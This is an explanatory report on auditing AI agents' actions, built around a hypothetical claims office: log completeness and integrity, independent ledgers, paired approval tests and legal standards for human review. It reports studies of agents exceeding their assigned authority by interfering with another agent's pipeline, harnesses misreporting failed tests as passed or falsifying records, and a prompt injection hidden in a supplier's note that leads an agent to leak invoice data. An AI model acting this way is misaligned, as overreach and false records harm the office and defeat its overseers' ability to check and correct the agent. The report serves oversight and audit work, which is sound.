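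The PCAOB's text, which took effect in 1983, treats the need to examine all the data as rare, partly because of the cost and time. Software has removed most of that cost for rules it can check. The IAASB, which writes the international auditing standards, is now revising its rules on evidence, and its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* lists the increased use of technology among the issues the revisions address.

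### Rules that no log field can decide

Software can check an amount, a payee or a time because the log has a field for each. A rule like "disclose nothing confidential" has no such field, so someone has to read the email, which the gateway may keep in full, and judge whether its contents were confidential. Zhao and colleagues accept that their method can't decide such rules from log fields.

But an auditor can often settle part of such a rule. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents a procedure for checking disclosures of patients' information against HIPAA, the American health privacy law. The procedure breaks a rule into conditions and uses the log to mark each one true, false or unknown. Some conditions are objective, such as who received a message, while others are subjective and need a person's input, such as whether a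 hospital believed that a death was suspicious. The procedure then produces a "residual policy", which contains only the conditions that are still open. Garg and colleagues prove that however the log grows later, it will satisfy the original rule exactly when it satisfies the residual policy.

They estimated that software could settle every condition in 17 of the 84 HIPAA clauses about transmitting information, and at least 80% of the conditions in 24 more. In the other 43, about half of the total, it could settle less than 80%. Software could probably settle a larger share of the conditions in a claims office's payment rules, where most conditions are amounts and names, but perhaps not in its confidentiality rules.

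Suppose the office forbids its agent to send medical details to outsiders without the claimant's consent, and the agent sent 800 emails in September. Software finds that 500 went to addresses inside the office and that consent on file covers another 210. People then have to read only the remaining 90.

An auditor who relies on labels instead of reading the contents can miss confidential information. Garg and colleagues assume that senders tag each message with the kind of information it contains, and they acknowledge that a tag may not match the contents. Software can fully check a rule against emailing any file marked confidential, but an agent could paste a paragraph from a marked file into an ordinary email without breaking that rule. An auditor who has checked only the labels should say so, and shouldn't report that nothing confidential left the office.

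Rules about purpose, such as one that lets the agent open medical files only to assess a claim, are even harder to audit. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) shows that a log can prove a violation, but only if it records something that nobody pursuing the permitted purpose would have done. Opening a stranger's medical file during a claim for a dented car door would probably meet that test. If the agent opens the claimant's own file after an injury, the log fits the permitted purpose but may fit another one just as well. The paper therefore calls proving compliance "practically impossible". It adds that this matters little, because the party under audit at least behaved as though it were obeying. That may not satisfy an office concerned about what happens to the information afterwards.

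Language models could help with the reading. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 900 transcripts of agents' work from research benchmarks. A model first turned each transcript into a factual summary, or ledger, without seeing any rule. The same model then read the ledger with one rule and scored how suspicious the agent's conduct looked. The researchers measured how often a transcript with a violation scored higher than one without, where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. For a rule against emailing anyone the user hadn't mentioned, the result was 0.840 with the ledgers and 0.591 with the full transcripts.

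Even at 0.840, the model ranks about one pair in six the wrong way round. The ledgers also failed on rules about the content of messages, which are the rules the office most needs help with. For now, a model's score might help people choose which emails to read first, but an auditor shouldn't treat it as a verdict.

For the 90 emails, the office could write down what counts as a medical detail, have two people read each email separately, and ask a third to settle any disagreements. The auditor could then report that software cleared 710 emails, that both readers found medical details in 2 of the other 90, and that the readers disagreed about 4. Those 2 are violations under the office's definition. If the third reader can't settle the 4, they are undecidable. A more detailed log wouldn't help, so the office needs a clearer definition of a medical detail.

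## Which records of an agent's actions can an auditor rely on?

How far an auditor can rely on a record depends on what it contains and who wrote it. The office's auditor checked September's medium claims using both an approval log with names, amounts and times and a list of payments that the agent could not edit. The auditor could not have reached the same verdicts if the log had left out the amounts, or if the agent's own team had written both records.

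### What a record has to contain

Nian and colleagues start from the finding that an auditor hopes to reach. A finding that can survive a dispute identifies an action, the circumstances in which the agent took it, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence from tampering. Each part requires something different from the records, which gives five dimensions of auditability. Records can fail on any one of them while meeting the other four:

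| Dimension | What the auditor has to establish | How the office could fail on this alone |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | What the agent did | The log shows that the agent edited a claim file, but not what it changed |
| Context | What happened around the action | The log shows an approved payment, but not that a handler had refused the same payment an hour earlier |
| Checkable policy | Whether the action complied | The approver must not be the person who assessed the claim, and no record names the assessor |
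| Responsibility | Who or what caused the action | The log shows that the payments agent sent the money, but not who gave it the job |
| Integrity | Whether anyone has altered the record | The IT team can edit any entry without leaving a trace |

An auditor needs context to tell whether a payment that succeeds at the second attempt was an honest correction or a way round a refusal. Even if the log shows no refusal, there may have been one, because the software may not record refusals. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may be needed to tell these cases apart, but leave the problem open.

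The rule about assessors is undecidable because one field, the assessor's name, is missing. Nian and colleagues prove that more entries can't make up for such a gap, provided the field is missing from every entry that could help to decide the rule. If the software had logged the assessor's name during the assessment, the auditor could take it from that entry, even though the approval entry leaves it out.

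The other four dimensions depend on integrity, because anyone who can edit the log unnoticed can change the amount, the approver or the name of the agent. Nian and colleagues argue that all five dimensions are necessary but don't claim to have proved them sufficient.

### Integrity and completeness

A record has integrity if nobody has altered it since it was made, but it may still be incomplete. Organisations often present tamper-evident logs as audit trails, but tamper evidence shows only whether someone has altered the logs.

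The usual protection is a hash chain. The software computes a hash, or fingerprint, for each entry from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes entry 40 in the office's log from £2,900 to £2,400, the entry no longer matches its hash. If they recompute that hash, entry 41 no longer matches its own, which was computed from the old one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine, uses a hash chain and also numbers the entries. Its checking program recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first break.

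Someone who can rewrite the whole log can change an entry, recompute every hash from that entry onwards and produce a consistent chain. The auditor can detect this only if an outside party already holds a copy of one of the replaced hashes. Deleting the latest entries is even easier. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test in which the chain revealed every change to an entry's time, tool or other details, but not the deletion of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. If the outside party holds the latest hash and its entry number, the auditor can detect this deletion too.

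A digital signature shows who vouches for the entries. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those contents. Nian and colleagues rank signed records highest on a four-level scale of integrity, followed by hash-chained records, append-only records (from which nobody can delete entries), and records with no protection. But if the agent's team holds the key, it can also sign false entries.

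Dai and colleagues showed that a hash chain gives little protection against a harness that writes false records. They added a hash chain to one harness's record and made the harness falsify what it wrote. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check all 28 times, because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

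### Why the agent's own log can't show full compliance

Zhao and colleagues prove that this gap is unavoidable. They extend the argument about the March emails, in which the same log fits two histories, to any log the agent's team writes, however detailed.

Suppose the agent's log lists 540 proper payments for September. The agent may also have made a 541st without authority and omitted it. Nothing in the log can rule this out, so the log alone can't support a claim of full compliance.

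Signatures and hash chains don't change this, because the team signs and chains the same 540 entries in both histories. Giving the latest hash to an outside party doesn't help either, since that party receives the same hash in both. An honest team's log may well be complete, but the auditor needs some other record to find out whether it is.

The other record must also cover everything in the claim. An auditor can't check a claim about payments against a gateway that records emails but not payments. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a method for checking the results of tests on agents, similarly requires someone to commit to a set of items in advance, so that omissions are visible. A researcher who plans 200 test runs knows to expect 200 results, but an office can't know in advance how many payments its agent will make. It therefore needs a list from a system that every payment has to pass through.

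The proof by Zhao and colleagues assumes that the agent's team never invents actions, and it also makes assumptions about the independent records. The result about the agent's own log survives if they fail, because the auditor then has even more possible histories to rule out. But the other records become less useful:

- The model assumes that the agent's team can't alter the independent records. If one engineer can edit both the gateway's list and the agent's log, the auditor has two copies of the team's own account.
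- It assumes that the independent systems record accurately whatever passes through them. If the gateway drops entries at busy times, a perfect match with the agent's log no longer shows that every payment was proper.
- It assumes that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's holder. If handlers share passwords, a grant shows only that somebody used the account.

### Can a careful reader spot a false record?

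Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor could notice something odd in a false log without having another record. They used software that writes and repairs code, and had five harnesses run fourteen programming tasks twice each, giving 140 primary runs. Three AI models from different companies then read the harness's record of each run, along with the output of a failing test and the final code changes.

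The models named the fault correctly in 91%, 81% and 74% of runs when they had the records, but none did so in more than 17% of runs when they had only the final code.

The models were much worse at telling whether a record was true. The researchers took 115 records and made a copy of each with one item removed, changed or added. The model that best told them apart flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers did no better. A majority of the three people who read each record flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

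The models also overrated their evidence. Each had to quote the passages it relied on and mark those that were based on something other than the agent's own words. The share they marked was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share a mechanical check found. A newer model might read more carefully, but it would still have nothing to compare the record with.

Dai and colleagues therefore kept an independent record, which they call a ledger. One part logged every message between the harness and the language model, and the other logged every program the harness started and every file that changed. Software compared the ledger with the harness's record, looking for items that appeared in only one of them.

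The most convincing test used three of the harnesses and a model from a third company, and the researchers fixed the comparison rules before running the agents. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It also reported missing messages in 15 of the clean records, but these were real omissions. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects some of the model's replies and records neither the reply nor the rejection.

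In an earlier round, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand. They widened the exemptions after reading those records, which cut the false alarms to one. The later test is better evidence because the researchers could not adjust its rules to fit the results.

A ledger's reliability also depends on where it is kept. In another experiment, a harness reported a failing test as passed, both to the model and in its own record. The ledger of messages then contained the same false result. But the ledger of programs included the test's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, and this exposed the false report in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to misreport. A payment gateway that records only what the agent requested has a similar weakness, because the bank may have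 paid something else.

These were programming tasks lasting at most seven minutes, and a single research team ran the ledger. Nobody has measured how well the comparison works on a month of office payments, though payments should be easier to match than messages because they have amounts and reference numbers.

### Reconciling two lists of payments

Suppose the claims office's auditor compares the agent's log with the gateway's list for one morning in September:

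| Payment | Agent's log | Gateway's list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 701 | £640 to a roofer | £640 to a roofer | The entries match |
| 702 | £310 to a plumber | No entry | No such payment left the office |
| 703 | £450 to a glazier | £540 to a glazier | The log gives the wrong amount |
| 704 | No entry | £220 to a builder | The log is missing a payment |
| Total | £1,400 in three payments | £1,400 in three payments | |

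The two records show the same number of payments and the same total, so an auditor who compared only those figures would find nothing wrong. Tracing from the log to the gateway's list reveals the problems with 702 and 703, but finding 704 requires tracing from the list back to the log.

A mismatch between the records isn't always a violation. For example, a payment that the agent logs just before midnight on 30 September may pass through the gateway on 1 October. Matching records also don't show that the agent had authority, because both could correctly show the £640 going to the wrong roofer.

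Reconciliation works best if both systems record the same reference number. Without a shared number, the auditor has to match payments by payee, amount and time, and could easily confuse two £200 payments to the same garage on the same day.

The September audit had a weakness of this kind, because the auditor used the agent's log to match each payment to a claim. A harness that recorded the wrong claim numbers could have hidden the split £4,800 claim. The office could avoid this by having the gateway require a claim number and check it against the claims database before each payment.

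### Cost and privacy

Recording each action before it happens adds a delay. Nian and colleagues measured this delay using Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Aegis checks each request against the policy, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person, and creates a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive requests, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of requests. These figures include the round trip to Aegis but not the time a person would take to approve a request. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay.

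Hashes and signatures probably don't account for most of that delay. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) puts them at about 0.2 milliseconds per operation on an ordinary computer. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* reports a similar figure for all of its checks on a request with one tool call, but does not measure them under heavy load. The figures for Aegis need independent confirmation, because some of its developers helped write the paper. In a separate test on 500 harmless requests, Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2%, and each false alarm may take up far more than 8.3 milliseconds of a staff member's time.

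Storage is a larger burden. The ledger that Dai and colleagues kept took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, mainly because two harnesses rewrote their entire record at every step. The necessary part of the ledger was only 1.08 times the size of those records. For a claims office, the largest expense would probably be staff to run the second system and investigate mismatches.

Privacy is a harder objection, since a log that contains every letter and claim file also contains medical and financial details. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with data-protection rules but don't offer a worked-out solution. Zhao and colleagues recommend including only the fields needed to reach a verdict in the independent record, and limiting who can read it and how long the office keeps it. To check payments, the gateway needs the payee, amount, time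 and claim number, but not the claimant's diagnosis.

An office can also erase personal details without breaking the hash chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the software encrypts and stores the contents of each action, and computes the chain from a hash of those contents. When the retention period ends, it deletes the encrypted contents but keeps the rest of the entry, including the hash and the decision. An auditor can still check that nobody has altered the chain and see that the system allowed an action, but can no longer read the details. The office therefore needs to finish its audit before erasing anything a verdict depends on.

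Hashes don't always hide the data they were made from. If the office hashes only the amount of a payment, someone can try every amount up to £5,000 until one produces the same hash. Adding a secret random value to the amount before hashing prevents this.

### When people and agents share an account

An auditor can have a complete, unaltered list of payments and still not know who made them. If a handler and an agent use the same login, the gateway records the account but not which of them used it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that every later log then has the same ambiguity.

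An improper payment that the agent makes through a handler's login may look proper, and a proper payment that a handler makes through the agent's account may look like a breach by the agent. Using the wrong account also distorts the mix audit. If handlers settled 30 small claims through the agent's account, the office would report the agent's share of its 1,000 claims as 57% instead of 54%.

To fix this, the office has to give people and agents separate identifiers in advance, as South recommends. For a month that has already passed without them, the auditor can look for other evidence, such as login times or the gateway's record of which program connected.

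The company that supplies the language model may also have useful records. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all were identical to the copies in their ledger. If the provider has no record of calls from the office's agent around the time of a disputed payment, a person may well have made the payment, although it could also have been a delayed or automatic transfer.

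Attribution becomes harder when the evidence is split between organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that each organisation's logs and identity systems are separate by default. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained an attack while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own tests. The two investigations had to be connected before it became clear that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

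Chocron and colleagues propose a way to make that connection faster. An investigator places a distinctive code, such as an invented return number, in text that the unknown agent will read. The agent passes the text to its language model, and the company that hosts the model searches its logs for the code to find the customer's account. The method requires the company's cooperation and doesn't work for agents whose operators run the model themselves. It also identifies only the account behind the agent, so an auditor would still need to find out what the agent was authorised to do.

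### Actions that pass no gateway

A gateway can record only what passes through it. A claims agent might pay through an old bank login that nobody closed, or delete a file on the office's own server. Neither action would appear in the gateway's records, and comparing those records with the agent's log would not reveal them if they were also missing from the log.

An organisation can close the routes that bypass the logging system. In their 84 later runs, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a network whose only exit led through the logging system, and no outside connection succeeded in any run. Similarly, an office can have its bank accept payments only from the gateway.

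An auditor can also look for an action's effects. The bank's statement lists every payment that left the account, whichever route it took. It may not show whether a person or the agent made a payment, but the auditor can see that there is a payment to explain. For a deleted file, the auditor could use a server log of file changes that the agent's team does not control.

The services that an agent uses could also provide evidence. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt for every request it receives from an agent. Because the service holds the signing key, neither the agent nor its operator can forge a receipt. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. Creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time, excluding the time to send it to the log.

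Receipts, like other records, can be incomplete. If 20 receipts exist and the log's operator returns only 10, the owner may not realise that the rest are missing, even if all 10 are genuine. An agent that contacts no participating service leaves no receipt. Figuera also acknowledges that as of 2026 no services had adopted the system.

Some actions will have no independent record, so the office has to limit its claim to those that do. With complete bank statements, it may be able to show that every payment from its account in September was within authority, but it can't show that the agent never read a file it shouldn't have.

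## Did human approval actually control the action?

In the September audit, a medium claim passed if the approval log held a matching entry made before the payment. Such an entry may not show that a person controlled the payment, because the software might have paid the garage whatever the handler clicked, or the handler might have clicked "approve" without looking at the invoice. The auditor therefore has to find out whether the payment depended on the approval and whether the handler actually made a decision. A test of the software can answer the first question, but the second requires evidence on how reviewers work, which is much less clear-cut.

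### Refusals that stop work and approvals that finish it

*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides control into two obligations. Refusal safety means that once a person refuses an action, its effect never happens. An agent that pays a refused claim and then reverses the payment has still failed. Authorization completeness means that every approved action happens within a set time, provided it is still possible, the approval still stands and any conditions still hold.

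Preventing refused effects is trivial if approved actions don't also have to be completed, and vice versa. Deng and colleagues ran a program that never acted, which prevented all 100 refused effects but completed none of the 100 approved actions, and a program that always acted, which did the reverse. An auditor who tests only refusals would therefore give a perfect score to a program that never acts.

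The method is to run the same case twice, once with an approval and once with a refusal. The claims office could do it like this:

1. Make a copy of the claims and payment systems in which no real money can move, and run a medium claim up to the point where the agent asks for approval.
2. Save everything in that state.
3. Approve the request, let the agent run for a fixed time, and look for £2,400 to the garage on the copy's list of payments.
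4. Restore the saved state, refuse the same request, let the agent run for the same time, and look again.

The auditor reads the list of payments because an agent can announce a payment that it never made. There are four possible results:

| After approval | After refusal | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | Not paid | The decision controlled this payment |
| Paid | Paid | The software pays whatever the handler chooses |
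| Not paid | Not paid | Approved work gets lost, and the refusal proves nothing, since the software may be unable to pay at all |
| Not paid | Paid | The software treats the two answers the wrong way round |

One pair covers only one kind of request, so the office should also try a claim with two payments, where the handler approves one and refuses the other. It should repeat each pair several times because a language model can behave differently from run to run.

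### Where decisions got lost

Deng and colleagues ran 100 pairs with each of three language models, using simulated shop tools for jobs such as cancelling orders and changing addresses. The agents carried out none of the 300 refused actions and completed 293 of the 300 approved ones. In one of the seven failures, the agent cancelled one order and then asked again about another that the person had already approved. In another, it found a price difference and asked for confirmation, as a careful employee might. The refusal result is encouraging, but with only 100 refusals per model, each model's true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

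The software around the model did worse. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, recorded approvals correctly, but when a job with parallel or branching steps resumed after a pause, it didn't always put the approved step back in its queue. It left 336 of 672 approved actions undone, although none of the 672 refused actions ran. When the researchers repaired the scheduling in a copy of the code, all 672 approved actions finished. These runs reused 42 tasks under different conditions, so they don't show that CrewAI loses half of all approvals in ordinary use.

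Agno, another framework, acted on approvals that no longer applied. In one test, a person approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up the reserve, and the transfer went out anyway in all four cases with each model. In a related test, the person withdrew one transfer and approved a different one in a typed message. Typing the message didn't cancel the approval already in the queue, so the old transfer went out before the software processed the message. An auditor should therefore test whether the system still acts after an approval is withdrawn or its condition is broken.

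The most worrying failures came from public workflows built with n8n, a tool for linking applications into automatic routines. Deng and colleagues selected 100 workflows and could make a fair comparison in 59. A refusal stopped the action in 55 of them. In the other four, the action went ahead:

- Three workflows asked a person for a decision and then never tested which answer the person had given. One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production, and one published a social media post.
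- The fourth followed its route for refusals correctly, but that route wrote "Approved" in the status field. Changing the word to "Pending" fixed it.

All four would pass a check that an approval step exists, because each has a step that stops and waits for a person. The fault comes after that step, and only a refusal exposes it. Past records might not expose it either. In a month when nobody refused anything, every action would have a matching approval. (Four in 59 is about 7%, but the researchers chose workflows whose approval routes they could interpret, so the figure doesn't estimate how common the fault is.)

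A paired test shows only how the software behaved on the day of the test. To check September, the auditor can take each refusal in the approval log and confirm that no payment followed, then take each approval and check whether the payment went out. The decisions have to come from the authorization server's log, because a confirmation in the agent's chat window does not grant authorization.

### When the law disregards a reviewer

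Courts and regulators have had to decide whether a person really made a decision, because a rule in European data protection law depends on the answer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article does not apply if a company can show that a person took part, so some companies have an incentive to add a person who does very little.

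Metikoš's *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023) summarises European guidelines as requiring more than symbolic involvement from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied that idea on 4 April 2023 in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, Uber did not show that this work was much more than a purely symbolic act. Nobody had heard the drivers, and the court had no examples or figures for drivers the team had spoken to before a final decision. The court therefore treated the deactivations as solely automated, as BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* also reports.

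The drivers had asked for an explanation of the decisions. The court held that they were entitled to one only if the decisions were solely automated, so the result depended on the quality of the human review. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision.

The court also treated missing evidence differently than an authority auditor would. Uber had to show that its human review was real, and it lost because it couldn't, even though its investigators in Kraków may have been careful. An auditor with the same sparse records might have called the matter undecidable. An office that wants to rely on its reviewers in a legal dispute should keep records of what they did.

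Uber's later case in the Netherlands concerned decisions with no human reviewer. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, which cooperated in the case, attributes the fine to a "complete absence of human intervention" in deactivations for suspected fraud and low customer ratings. Uber disputes this and told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and would appeal.

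British law has replaced Article 22 with new articles, 22A to 22D, which ask whether there was "meaningful human involvement". ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK regulator, says that the person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
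- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data behind the decision.

The person should meet these criteria for every decision before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, since no human would have been involved in the unchecked decisions. The regulator also tells organisations to record how the person took part. It lists denial of insurance as something that can make a decision significant, so a claims office that refuses a claim could well fall under these rules.

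The guidance may still change. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation closed on 29 May 2026 and that the statutory code is not expected before 2027. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

### What reviewers leave behind

An auditor can check the delegation schedule for a reviewer's formal authority and the approval log for the timing of a decision. It is harder to check whether the reviewer considered the case. Thinking leaves no record, so the auditor has to rely on indirect signs.

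The time spent on each decision is the easiest evidence to obtain. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the diagnosis with a list of acceptable procedures, and doctors signed the resulting denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. According to internal records, one doctor denied 121,000 requests in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace.

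Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) said that the process used simple code-matching software for about 50 low-cost procedures, ran after patients had received treatment, and produced denials for less than 1% of the company's claims. Cigna did not explain the 1.2 seconds there. If matching codes needs no medical judgement, as Cigna might argue, then the doctor's signature adds nothing. Many American states also require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds.

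A very short time before approval can show that nobody read the file. A long time is much weaker evidence that someone did, because the handler may have left the claim open while away. Short times can also mislead when someone has supervised the work in another way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that software developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt it when necessary review approval requests less closely. It also found that only 20% of developers logged or audited agents' actions, so most would have trouble proving that they had been watching.

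A log of what the reviewer opened is better evidence, if the system keeps one. A handler who never opened the garage's invoice can't have compared it with the amount, unless the approval screen displayed both. But opening a document doesn't prove that anyone read it. The approval screen may also show too little for a reviewer to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt can show a routine-looking command that runs a script, but not what the script will do, so the user can't tell what they are approving however long they study it.

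Managers like to quote rates of refusal and change, but these are easy to misread. If a handler refuses 2% of the agent's proposals, the handler may be careless, or the agent may be wrong only 2% of the time. The UK regulator took account of this in 2019. According to Data Protection Report (2019), it said organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system only if they also cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output.

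A trend in the approval rate is a little more informative than the rate alone. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents and found that their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. The code changes weren't getting smaller, and the rise was more closely related to each reviewer's experience than to the date, which counts against the explanation that the agents had simply improved. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Habituation is a plausible explanation, but reviewers may also have learned which agents to trust or how to give them better tasks, and approval rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

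Appeals seldom show whether the reviewers were right. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a denial from its matching process. A patient who did appeal waited seven months for an outside doctor to find that his $350 blood test had been necessary. If few people appeal, a low number of reversals is weak evidence that the other 95% were correctly denied.

Workload and the power to refuse help explain the other signs. A reviewer with 15 medium claims a day has time to read them, though that doesn't prove the reviewer did. A reviewer with hundreds of requests probably doesn't have time, and may switch the requests off. In 80 of the 290 reports about mishandled files, the agent's actions had gone through on automatic approval.

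People may have the authority to refuse a request but be unable to use it in practice. A report republished by PNHP, an American doctors' organisation, describes a Cigna dashboard that listed four minutes as the handling time for one kind of request. Medical directors told a colleague that they couldn't do the cases well in that time. The claims office's auditor should therefore read the handlers' targets as well as the delegation schedule, and check what happened after each refusal. If a manager routinely reversed the refusals, or the agent resubmitted each request until somebody approved it, the handlers had little power to refuse.

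### Planting errors for reviewers to catch

The most direct test is to put some wrong proposals among the real ones and count how many the reviewers refuse. The office might plant a claim with a stranger's bank details, or one that the agent has already paid. The gateway must hold these payments even if a handler approves them, and the office must leave the planted claims out of its monthly figures.

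Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, ran an experiment that an office could adapt. They gave each of 80 volunteers twelve requests from a simulated agent, six of them unsafe. In a typical unsafe case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note led the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asked to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool were allowed, so the request looked fine to anyone who didn't know how the agent had made the file.

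Each volunteer used one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

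Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the consequence may have helped further. The adjusted difference was 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, but the interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. People with the rearranged screen were faster than those with the log, so an auditor shouldn't assume that slower review is better.

Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They were unpaid volunteers reviewing unfamiliar work, so trained handlers might do better. But half of the requests were unsafe, and people may check less carefully in an office where nearly all requests are safe.

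The second-to-last column matters because a reviewer who refuses every claim would catch every planted error. An office should therefore also count wrongly refused claims, for the same reason that a paired test needs an approval.

Planted errors can also help interpret a low refusal rate. Suppose that over six months a handler reviews 300 real claims and correctly refuses 6, and catches 28 of 40 planted errors, or 70%. If the real errors were as easy to spot as the planted ones, the 6 refusals would be about 70% of the agent's real errors, so the agent would have made eight or nine errors and the handler would have missed two or three. With only 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could reasonably lie anywhere from 55% to 82%, so the handler could have missed between one and five.

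This estimate depends on planting realistic errors that people agree are errors. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. A duplicate payment is a fair test, unlike a repair bill that seems rather high, which a handler may have good reasons to approve.

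### Approving each action or a whole batch

Careful review takes time, so an office has to choose which actions to review carefully. The claims office's agent took 20,000 actions in September, or about 1,000 per working day. Approving them all at 33 seconds each would take one person more than nine hours a day. The 300 medium claims come to about 15 a day, which a handler could review in two and a half hours at ten minutes each.

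*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. The software blocks some actions, lets low-risk ones through and sends the rest to a person. The UK regulator similarly expects approval thresholds in proportion to the risk, according to the account of its call for evidence on AI agents in Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

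Approving each action separately ties a named person to an exact payee and amount, but it can hide harm that builds up over several steps. A handler who saw five separate requests for £960 might approve each one without noticing that they came to £4,800 on a single claim. Batch approval shows the payments together with their total, so the handler has a better chance of noticing.

When someone approves decisions in a batch, they may not look at the individual items. Whether they considered each case that significantly affects someone matters more than how many times they signed. A handler who reads twelve storm claims and then approves them with one signature has reviewed them all. But if a doctor signs 50 denials in ten seconds, the doctor hasn't reviewed any of them, and under the UK draft guidance those decisions would have no meaningful human involvement.

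A standing approval, such as the one for the towing firm, is different because the person approves a rule before the payments exist. That seems reasonable for small, routine payments, where the rule leaves the agent little to judge, but an office shouldn't report it as human review of each payment.

The case for reviewing medium claims individually is strong, because the schedule requires it and the volume is manageable. If handlers sign several claims together, the batch should be a fixed list with a total and an expiry time. They must be able to strike out one claim and approve the rest, and any later change to a claim should cancel its approval.

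The office should also run the paired test on whole batches. When Deng and colleagues approved two order cancellations in one reply, Google's Agent Development Kit carried out only one of them, in all three tasks and with every model. When they sent the same approvals separately, it carried out both.

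## How often do agents exceed their authority?

An auditor who expects one violation in a thousand payments will plan a different test from one who expects one in five. In several experiments in 2026, researchers measured violation rates from 0% to 100%. Much of that range comes from how they set up the tasks, so the rates are poor forecasts for a claims office. The conditions that raised or lowered the rates are more useful, because an auditor can look for them in the workplace.

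### Listing the forbidden option

Kanchi tested what leads an agent to interfere with another agent's work. Two copies of the same model shared a simulated computer system, and each had to get its own software release through a pipeline before a deadline. Each agent's account also let it cancel or restart the other's jobs, although its written assignment didn't cover them. A program with no AI model in it read the logs and counted a violation whenever an agent changed something the delegation record assigned to the other.

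Kanchi varied whether the agents competed for their reward, whether the options shown to an agent included actions on the other agent's pipeline, and whether the list of options stated what those actions would achieve. Three models went through 52 runs in each combination. The table gives the number of runs with a violation.

| Condition | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
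| Action not listed (four combinations) | 0 in each | 0 in each | 0 in each |
| Listed, no competition, effect not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed, no competition, effect stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Listed, competition, effect not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Listed, competition, effect stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

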